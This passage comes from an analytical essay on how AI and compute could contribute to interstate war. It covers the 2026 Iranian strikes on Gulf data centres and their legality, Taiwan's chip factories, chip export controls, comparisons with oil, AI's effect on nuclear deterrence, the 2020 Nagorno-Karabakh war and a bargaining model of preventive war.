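RUSI offers three explanations for the strikes. They could scare investors away from Gulf states that had spent heavily to attract American technology companies. They might disrupt enemy forces, or at least reveal whether those forces relied on the sites. And they made ordinary people feel the war's effects when their bank payments failed. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings, which makes the first and third explanations more convincing than the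 second.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on military use. Because Claude, which US forces reportedly used through Maven, runs on AWS, the article concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. This is true of AWS as a company, but AWS has data centres in dozens of countries, and there is no public evidence that it did that work in the Gulf. It is also unclear how much AI of any kind ran in the buildings Iran hit, which were general-purpose cloud sites. The known disruption was mostly to everyday services.

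American and Israeli forces bombed data centres too. They hit at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers.

### Whether the sites were lawful targets

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a military objective, and forbids attacks on civilian objects. A building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not by themselves make its data centres military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the fullest legal analysis of the strikes, explains that the building itself must serve the military, or be about to.

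Nobody has shown publicly that the Gulf data centres were used for military purposes. US rules require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises an exception. But data takes time to travel, so a force using AI in urgent operations has reason to want computers nearby. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf sites was therefore more likely to involve running AI than storing files.

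Iran's first explanation, that it bombed a data centre to find out whom the centre served, weakens its legal case. An attacker has to establish what a building is before striking it, and must presume that it is civilian if there is doubt.

If a military did use the sites, lawyers disagree about how to count the harm to civilians. The United States and Israel hold that a building containing military servers is a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers in it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh that loss against the military gain. Even on this stricter view, an outage in banking apps counts for little unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger, though the failure of a hospital's systems could count for much more.

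Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. They see no sign of military use and point out that a bomb cannot hit only one customer's servers. Just Security says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but that too little is public to reach a definite verdict. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all.

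Much of this dispute depends on facts that cloud companies keep secret, such as their customer lists and the location of each customer's data. Work can also move from one region to another within the same network. An attacker who took the law seriously would therefore seldom know enough to strike. But the secrecy would not stop a less scrupulous attacker, who could always allege some military use that the company could hardly disprove without revealing what its other buildings do.

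Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military work out of data centres that also serve civilians. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Separate facilities cost money and may mean giving up the best chips, which is why Israel says it needs commercial providers. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that governments determine much of the risk to civilians in peacetime, when they decide where data centres go and how to protect them.

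### From a target to a cause of war

Iran hit Amazon's data centres in a war that had already begun, so the strikes are evidence of what states attack in wars, not of why wars start. UNIDIR describes one way data centres could still spread a war. A military may run its software on machines in a neutral country, and its enemy may bomb them there. That could start a war between the neutral country and the attacker.

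The Gulf is an imperfect example of this. Iran had fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states on 28 February, the day before it hit the data centres, and some of its targets were American bases. The UAE and Bahrain would have been attacked even if they had no servers on their territory.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is where compute seems most likely to play a part in starting a war. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. TSMC's factories there make most of the world's best AI chips, including Nvidia's. If China captured the factories intact, it could supply its own AI companies and cut off American ones. In a 2022 speech, the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. Her speech shows that the idea has circulated in Beijing, though she was not announcing government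 policy.

Taiwan's chip factories also raise the stakes for the United States, which would lose its main source of advanced chips in an invasion. The Modern War Institute adds that Taiwan is building AI data centres in the south. Most invasion scenarios focus on ports and the area around Taipei, in the north, but planners may also have to consider an attempt to seize the data centres.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that Taiwan's chip industry protects it, because China needs the chips and other countries have a strong interest in keeping them flowing. This argument is stronger if the factories would stop working in a war. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force. Its factories need a constant supply of chemicals, spare parts and software from Japan,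 Europe and the United States, which an invasion would interrupt. McKinney and Harris went further in *Broken Nest* (2021) and proposed that Taiwan deter China by threatening to destroy the factories itself.

Fearon's bargaining model helps show when each argument is right. Suppose the island without its chip factories is worth 1 to each side, the factories are worth another 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Without the factories, the bargaining range covers a fifth of the prize. If the factories were certain to survive a war, the two sides would lose a total of 0.2 by fighting over a prize of 2, and the range would shrink to a tenth. If war were certain to destroy them, the total loss would be 1.2, and the range would widen to three-fifths. The two effects cancel out, leaving the range at a fifth, when the factories have an 80 per cent chance of surviving.

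On these invented numbers, the factories make a settlement harder only if they would very probably still work after a war, and few people who know the industry expect that. But the calculation assumes that China benefits from the factories in peacetime, and American export controls restrict which AI chips TSMC may make for Chinese companies. Those restrictions reduce what China would lose if war destroyed the factories. China might even gain from their destruction if the United States and its allies lost more.

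A third position is that chips matter much less to Beijing than sovereignty. China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law allows the use of force if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. None of these conditions concerns semiconductors. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023), also expects political considerations to outweigh economic ones.

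If this is right, the factories do little directly to encourage or deter a Chinese attack. They would still affect how other countries respond, which China's leaders have to take into account. An American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would know what losing the chips meant for the US economy and for AI. If China believes this makes US intervention more likely, the factories help to deter an attack. But if war comes anyway, they make it more likely that the United States joins and that two nuclear powers fight each other.

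### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has revised the limits several times. In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Many observers saw this as retaliation.

Chinese companies have got round American chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this loophole by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips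 abroad, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Controls like these also affect countries they do not target. To receive American chips, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei, Responsible Statecraft reports. G42 later became one of only two non-American companies on an IRGC target list, which the article attributes to G42's decision to side with the United States. Iran may have had other reasons, but a country that joins one power's supply chain becomes a more natural target for that power's enemies.

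So far, the dispute over chips has led to licences, bans and smuggling, but not to fighting. The precedent that worries people most is the American oil embargo on Japan. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from American suppliers and had limited reserves. That December it attacked American, British and Dutch territories, partly to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

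A chip embargo puts less immediate pressure on its target than an oil embargo. Oil is used up when it is burned, but chips work for years, so a country that can't buy more keeps the computing power it has. China can also make its own chips, though less advanced ones. But an embargo slows the growth of its computing power relative to its rivals'. Leaders who expect AI to decide the balance of power could still find this alarming, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists fear of falling behind among the ways an AI race might lead to war.

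### How far compute resembles oil

People have compared compute to oil throughout the Iran war. *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, likens Iran's threats against data centres to closing the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison is useful because oil has been essential to armies and economies for a century, and scholars have studied how often states fight over it.

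States go to war over oil less often than most people think. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding examined a century of conflicts between states and found minor clashes over oil, but no major war that a country had started to seize it. She argues that conquest is a poor way of getting oil because an attacker has to invade, occupy the territory, endure retaliation from other countries, and persuade foreign oil companies to work there afterwards.

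Meierding addresses two apparent exceptions to her argument. Germany and Japan both set out to capture oil fields in the Second World War, but she classes these as campaigns within wars that had begun for other reasons. Japan, for example, had been fighting China since 1937. When Iraq invaded oil-rich Kuwait in 1990, she argues, Saddam Hussein acted mainly because he believed the United States was determined to bring him down, and he saw Kuwait's oil as a way to survive.

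These classifications are open to dispute. Japan's attack in 1941 brought the United States into a war it had stayed out of, and the timing is hard to explain without the embargo. The best reply to Meierding, though, rests on many wars. Jeff Colgan's *Fueling the Fire* (2013), published before her book, finds that oil contributed to between a quarter and a half of the interstate wars since 1973. He identifies eight ways oil can do this, and outright seizure is only one of them. Oil income can protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home, for example, and states may fight to stop a rival from dominating the oil market or to protect shipping routes.

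Meierding and Colgan can both be right, since a resource may help to cause wars even if nobody fights them to capture it. Meierding's argument against seizure is even stronger for compute than for oil, because a chip factory has no reserve in the ground that survives when the plant is destroyed. When retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, crews put out the last of the fires within the year and the oil was still underground.

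| Asset | What a captor would get | Whether the owner could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil field | Reserves that survive even if the wells burn | No, because geology decides where oil is |
| Chip factory | Machines that soon stop without foreign parts, chemicals and engineers | Yes, but over years and at great cost |
| Data centre | Chips that still work if power and cooling do | Yes, and customers can move their work in the meantime |
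| AI model | A file that a spy could copy without an invasion | Yes, at once, if another copy exists |

A state that wants more compute can also build it, whereas a state without oil cannot create a deposit. Trained models are the least likely prize of war, because hackers or a disloyal employee can steal a copy, and the owner still has the original. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

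Compute resembles oil more as a target than as a prize. In the Second World War both sides bombed factories, oil facilities and power stations to weaken the enemy's forces. *The Next Strategic Target*, from the Israeli think tank JISS, predicts that data centres and chip plants will also become targets as armies come to depend on AI. The Gulf strikes only partly fit this prediction, because no military is known to have lost anything in them.

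Of Colgan's other routes from oil to war, fear of market domination applies best to chips. The United States might fight to keep China from controlling the supply of advanced chips even if it did not want to own the factories, and China might take risks to stop depending on a supply that the United States controls. No aggressive government yet stays in power on income from compute, as some have on oil revenue.

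## A military advantage that tempts a state to attack

AI could also give a country a reason to fight by making its armed forces much stronger, whatever the war is about. RAND lists this pathway first.

A military advantage leads to war only if it is large and rivals fail to copy or counter it in time. The state's leaders must also believe in the advantage, whether or not it is real, and have an aim that force would serve. Burdette and his co-authors point out in their *Bulletin* article that an advantage may deter war if the state that holds it is content with existing borders. If Taiwan had far better drones than China, it would be harder to invade, and nobody expects Taiwan to attack the mainland.

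A strong and dissatisfied state may still hold back. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a motive for using force leads to war only if deterrence fails. Leaders have to decide that attacking is a good idea despite what they might lose. If the victim has nuclear weapons, they could lose several of their own cities, so much of the argument about this pathway concerns whether AI could remove the threat of retaliation.

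### How long a lead would last

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, expects AI to make the next 15 years more dangerous but doubts that any country will stay ahead for long. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that rivalry over new technology is hard to predict because nobody knows at first how well the technology will perform, and because competitors soon copy an advance or find something better.

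A lead in research also takes time to become a military advantage. Fearon imagines an AI system with a brilliant design for a swarm of drones. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions about production and teach military units to use the drones, and they would disagree about much of it. He suspects that AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than any other's, which would depend more on that country's government and society than on AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), comparing armed forces that cannot absorb new technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

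The same OpenAI paper gives a good reason to doubt that rivals would catch up. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors go ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, but sensor science would already be 50 years ahead of where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired. A rival two years behind would be missing 20 years of ordinary progress. This is a thought experiment about scientific knowledge, which engineers would still have to turn into working sensors. But it shows that a lead too short to matter in earlier arms races could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research.

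Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how large a state's lead is. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior American officials still did not believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A rival that cannot see a shift in power has no reason to offer concessions that might prevent a war. But the leading state may be just as unsure of its lead, which is a reason not to risk a war.

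### What an advantage is worth against a nuclear power

Fearon doubts that even a very large lead in AI would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He wants his argument to hold however capable the systems become, so his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this change was more important than the size of the explosions, which people often associate with the nuclear revolution. The enemy has no reliable defence, and it cannot prevent the attack by striking first if its opponent has a secure second strike, meaning the opponent could retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a surprise attack.

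Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Fearon thinks North Korea no longer needs one. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not made an invasion possible, and Kim Jong Un has not stopped building his own.

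North Korea's nuclear weapons may have added to a deterrent that already worked. Between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, the country relied on an alliance with China and on artillery that could shell Seoul, and no one invaded it. Still, it is hard to see how a larger economy or better software would make North Korea safe to invade now.

Nuclear weapons do not rule out war between major powers, but in Fearon's view they change what decides the outcome. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the sides bid by taking risks. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the danger of nuclear war, or use a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to run the greater risk tends to win.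 Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and AI would not change that even if it made his enemies better at fighting.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, applies the same reasoning to Russia in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The US has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces. But American leverage is limited because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough.

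An advantage may be more tempting to a state with smaller aims. In 1954 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart wrote that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces its fullest early statement to a 1961 essay by Glenn Snyder. Fearon accepts part of the idea, and thinks the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, sometimes even from a nuclear power that cared less about it. Taiwan is a hard case for his argument because China and the United States could each misjudge how much the other would risk for the island.

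### Why a disarming strike would be so difficult

AI could undo the nuclear revolution if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them, or stop nearly every weapon the enemy fired. Fearon considers both unlikely.

He first tries to keep people in the debate from crediting AI with any power they can invent. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control a country's missiles, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, the AI could not know the result before the order went out. It also could not reliably predict an event that depends on countless unobserved interactions, such as whether a particular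 war would turn nuclear.

A disarming strike involves too many uncertain steps to predict this way. The attacker has to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers that may be in the air and weapons in buried stores, at about the same time. The operation would depend on thousands of pieces of equipment and software working as intended, and nobody could rehearse it at full scale. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but controllers run it every day and can learn from its failures. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation that has to work the first time.

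Destroying every submarine in a fleet would be difficult. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. In a real attack the chances would not be independent, and one unnoticed flaw in the tracking software might cause the attacker to miss the whole fleet.

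Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that part of the problem of tracking hidden weapons is too hard for any computer. Software has to combine data from many sensors, known as sensor fusion, and work out which signals come from the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the signals, and a third sensor raises the number of possible matches to about 13 trillion. Efficient methods exist for two sensors, but the general problem is NP-hard for three or more. According to Fearon's summary, Geist thinks that missing information and the complexity of the calculation make a disarming strike infeasible, possibly even with quantum computers. A defender can also keep making the problem harder by adding decoys.

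A good guess is often enough in ordinary targeting, but not for an attacker who must destroy every missile. Even so, a computer could easily match the signals from a few submarines if they were far apart and each signal was clear. Geist's case therefore depends less on computing theory than on whether the signals stay weak and the decoys stay convincing.

A cyberattack might let the attacker avoid this search by disabling the enemy's command network. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. The defender could also isolate its most important systems from outside networks and combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

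Fearon thinks a perfect defence against missiles would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles, and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, can change course at random, and decoys are cheap. Even if a missile shield worked, its owner's enemies could deliver bombs in other ways. They could smuggle small devices into the country along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine has shown that smuggling weapons is practical, by hiding drones deep inside Russia and then using them to attack airfields. Enemies could also release undersea drones near the country's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seemingly in part because it worries about American missile defence.

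A country that has fallen behind in AI can still use many of these countermeasures. The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and intercontinental missiles can work with 1950s technology.

### The case that AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed argument on the other side. It argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, and that AI could make one affordable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware, which could make the hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI.

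That country could then afford several enormous projects at once. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Once the satellites had found a submarine, undersea drones would follow it. The radar satellites would also track missile trucks on land. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike and were launched.

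Pimpale also thinks greater accuracy would weaken leaders' moral reluctance to attack. Cold War planners needed huge warheads to be sure of destroying a missile silo, and the fallout would have killed tens of millions of people. He cites 2017 work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how much more accurate missiles have become. He estimates that a disarming strike with low-yield warheads might kill only tens of thousands.

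Pimpale's cost estimate is the weakest part of his case. He supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on overheads such as legal work. If AI made all of that free, their total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production itself would also have to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some savings in production. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand. But he also says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, and much of the remaining cost is for materials and manual work.

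His argument that relative costs matter is stronger. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. Decoys could shift it back, because ten convincing decoys for each missile would force the defender to use 11 interceptors, at a cost of $1.1 million. Interceptors in orbit can avoid this by hitting missiles soon after launch, before the decoys separate, but at any moment most of these interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth.

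Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that money would be enough. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided without noticing each other. Undersea drones cannot operate for long or communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

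During the Cold War, between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This shows that a state can lose the protection of the sea for years. A navy can also practise tracking submarines in peacetime, so Fearon's point about testing applies more to the final attack than to the search. But the United States did not attack. The Soviet Union had other missiles, and American leaders had little to gain from a nuclear war even on favourable terms.

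Leaders would also have to trust the AI system. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would surely wonder whether the system was foolproof, since a mistake could kill millions of Americans.

Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as they are now arranged. He guesses that this would seldom lead to a planned attack, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other may strike first. He admits that rebuilding a weakened deterrent would be costly and could create dangers of its own. For example, among his own countermeasures, bombs hidden in foreign cities could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that needs no contact after launch could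 not be recalled.

Pimpale makes a similar prediction about the years before any disarming strike becomes possible. States that fear for their deterrent may build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Although he and Fearon disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, both expect efforts to prevent it to cause trouble. Governments' beliefs about AI may be enough to cause this trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks countries will take when adding AI to their nuclear forces.

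The Modern War Institute allows that AI could instead discourage a first strike. If both sides use AI to deceive each other, neither will know whether it has found the enemy's real weapons. That doubt could also encourage an arms race and more aggressive spying. Geist himself writes that the consequences of a world dominated by deception are "far from obvious".

### Attack and defence between conventional forces

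Most states have no nuclear weapons, and for them the older question of whether technology favours attack or defence still matters. In the best-known treatment of this question, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when seizing territory is easier than defending it. A state that fears attack then has reason to strike first, and a state that wants more land can expect to get it easily. The danger is greater if neighbours cannot tell whether a weapon is for attack or defence, because even a peaceful state looks threatening when it arms.

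One of Jervis's tests was how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend more than a dollar, attack has the advantage. Pimpale's comparison of missiles and interceptors is the same kind of test, but nuclear weapons reverse what the result implies for peace. Nuclear missiles keep the peace by guaranteeing retaliation, so cheap interceptors could make war more likely.

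Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence on land once both sides have it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Defenders could also lay remote-controlled mines. AI-assisted hacking might also discourage attacks, because commanders who suspect that an enemy has got into their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, and starting a war usually requires one.

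He allows for exceptions when only one side has the technology. China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's would also have a great advantage, at least for a while. Taiwan complicates the guess about defence even if both sides have the technology. Precise missiles would help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, but they would also help China sink the American ships that had to cross the sea to defend Taiwan and the political status quo.

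AI does little to clarify a state's intentions. Software that finds tanks works equally well for an invading army and a defending one, so a neighbour learns little from seeing a state acquire it.

Keir Lieber doubts that any of this has had much influence on decisions to go to war. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), he studied railways, the rapid improvement of guns and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that beliefs about whether technology favoured attack or defence rarely explained why leaders chose war. Leaders were more often pursuing political aims with whatever weapons they had. Tanks, for example, were not the reason Hitler wanted to conquer eastern Europe. Lieber's scepticism is notable because he also co-wrote the work on missile accuracy that Pimpale relies on. He thinks technology can change what armed forces can do, but that leaders decide whether to use those capabilities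 according to their aims.

His argument does not entirely refute RAND's pathway, which already assumes that leaders have a reason to use force. If a government has wanted a piece of territory for decades, politics explains why it wants the territory but not the timing of an attack, which a new weapon might explain.

### Azerbaijan's war in 2020

The war over Nagorno-Karabakh is a test case involving two states without nuclear weapons. Armenian forces had held the region, along with Azerbaijani districts around it, since a ceasefire in 1994. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan began an offensive that lasted 44 days. It used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. These weapons destroyed much of the Armenian side's artillery, armour and air defences. Azerbaijan captured the strategic town of Shusha and some of the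 surrounding districts by fighting, and regained the other districts under the ceasefire terms. It took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a one-day operation in 2023.

The war fits RAND's pathway well. Azerbaijan had a large advantage that Armenia failed to counter and an aim it had held for a generation. The bargaining model may also explain why the two did not settle. If Armenia still judged its strength by its victory in the 1990s, it had no reason to give up land that Azerbaijan now expected to take by force.

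But it is hard to say how much the drones influenced the decision. Azerbaijan had used its oil income to outspend Armenia on weapons for years. Talks had stalled, fighting had broken out in 2016 and again in July 2020, and Turkey was giving Azerbaijan strong political and military support. Russia's defence treaty with Armenia did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh. Any of these could have encouraged an attack. Outsiders can reasonably conclude only that drones made Azerbaijan more confident and may have affected when it attacked. The case supports Lieber's view that politics comes first, since the dispute began about 30 years before the drones arrived.

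The war is also weak evidence about AI. Human pilots flew the TB2s from the ground. Israel's Harop can home in on radar signals without a pilot, but this requires much simpler software than Maven uses.

Azerbaijan most likely succeeded because only it had modern drones in large numbers, while its opponent relied mostly on Soviet-designed air defences that were poor at stopping them. Its success therefore may not contradict Fearon's guess that better targeting favours defence. In Ukraine, where both armies have plenty of drones, attackers advance slowly and with heavy losses. Even in 2020, Azerbaijan needed infantry to occupy ground. Its infantry took Shusha in close fighting, partly in fog that kept drones away, and about 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in the war.

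A state that sees another win with drones may want to do the same before its own neighbours buy them. Countries without nuclear weapons are therefore in the most danger during a technology's early years, because they cannot threaten nuclear retaliation while they catch up.

### Hopes of a quick victory

A state may also start a war because it wrongly believes it has an advantage. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, warns in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that wars often begin when an aggressor has a theory of how to win quickly and fairly easily, and that such theories often depend on new technology. He thinks AI may be especially likely to encourage them. It speeds up fighting and helps attack command systems, so leaders might imagine they could win by killing the enemy's leadership at the start.

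O'Hanlon's first example is Germany in 1914, which had excellent railways and a powerful arms industry. Its war plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, was to defeat France quickly and then move its forces east against Russia. O'Hanlon attributes the plan to overconfidence. Four years later, after some ten million deaths, Germany had lost. Jervis also used 1914 as an example of leaders wrongly believing that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns and barbed wire in fact favored defenders.

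Lieber disputes this account in a 2007 article, using German military records to argue that the general staff did not expect a short and easy war. Helmuth von Moltke, its chief in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting. If Lieber is right, German leaders went to war for political reasons and with a fairly realistic idea of the danger. Historians still argue about this, but the two accounts are partly compatible, since Germany's generals could have feared a long war and still gambled on a plan that would work only if France fell quickly.

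Technology matters more in some of O'Hanlon's other examples than in others. After defeating France in 1940, Hitler expected to beat the Soviet Union so quickly that German troops went without winter coats. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would bring an easy victory. The government in Baghdad fell quickly, but a long war followed. O'Hanlon suggests that Putin's mistake in 2022 came from the easy seizure of Crimea eight years earlier, which owed more to surprise than to new weapons.

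O'Hanlon's examples are all wars that happened. To know whether new technology makes leaders reckless, we would also have to count the times when they had it and did not attack. The United States, for example, had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a lead over a rival that few states have ever had, but did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. O'Hanlon's examples show that false hopes of a quick victory can contribute to a war, but not how often a new weapon produces such hopes or how often leaders act on them.

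The 2026 attack on Iran is the closest recent match for O'Hanlon's worry about killing an enemy's leaders, and the Iranian government survived the death of its supreme leader. This could make future leaders more cautious, or they could decide that newer AI would bring better results, much as earlier believers in bombing blamed each disappointment on the aircraft of the day.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025), a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that AI will not affect deterrence in a uniform way, because AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces build into many other systems and deterrence takes many forms. To deter an attack, a state has to make a believable threat, but it also has to assure its rival that it will not carry out the threat if the rival holds back.

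AI could strengthen a state's threats but weaken its assurances. A fast, autonomous system may make retaliation more certain, but the rival may doubt that anyone could stop it once a crisis began. Better information about an enemy's forces and intentions should prevent some miscalculations, provided the software is reliable and its data are not badly biased. Lonergan presents these effects as possibilities for others to test, so her article gives more reason to doubt confident predictions than to accept any particular one.

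She also points out that states find it hard to show rivals what their AI can do. If a government reveals how its targeting software works, a rival can look for ways to deceive the software. If the government keeps it secret, the rival may doubt that it works well. A state with a real advantage could then fail to win the concessions its strength would otherwise bring, and might be tempted to prove its claims by fighting.

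## Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A state may also attack because it fears an advantage its rival does not have yet. RAND's second pathway is this kind of preventive war. The attacker might be losing a race to build AGI, or might have won it and want to stop others from catching up.

### How large a shift in power makes war pay

Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem, since a rising state cannot commit to staying generous once it is strong. Adding time to his bargaining model shows how large the shift in power has to be to cause war.

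Suppose two states, one declining and one rising, dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. Income is worth nine-tenths as much if it arrives a year later, so holding the territory for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the territory for good. If it fights next year or later, its chance is lower by d. War costs it c whenever it fights. Each year the rising state offers a division of the income, and the declining state accepts or fights.

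Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c. If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole year's income, which is 1. From next year, the rising state has to offer only what its rival could gain by fighting then. That is 10(0.6 − d) − c, or nothing if the figure is negative. So even if the declining state holds the whole prize this year, it attacks when

6 − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(0.6 − d) − c).

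| Cost of war (c) | Fall in chance of winning (d) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |

When war costs 1, a coming fall of 30 percentage points leads to war, but a fall of 5 points does not. The threshold is just under 6 points. If the same 30 points were lost in six yearly steps of 5, the declining state would never attack, because each year's income could make up for the small loss ahead.

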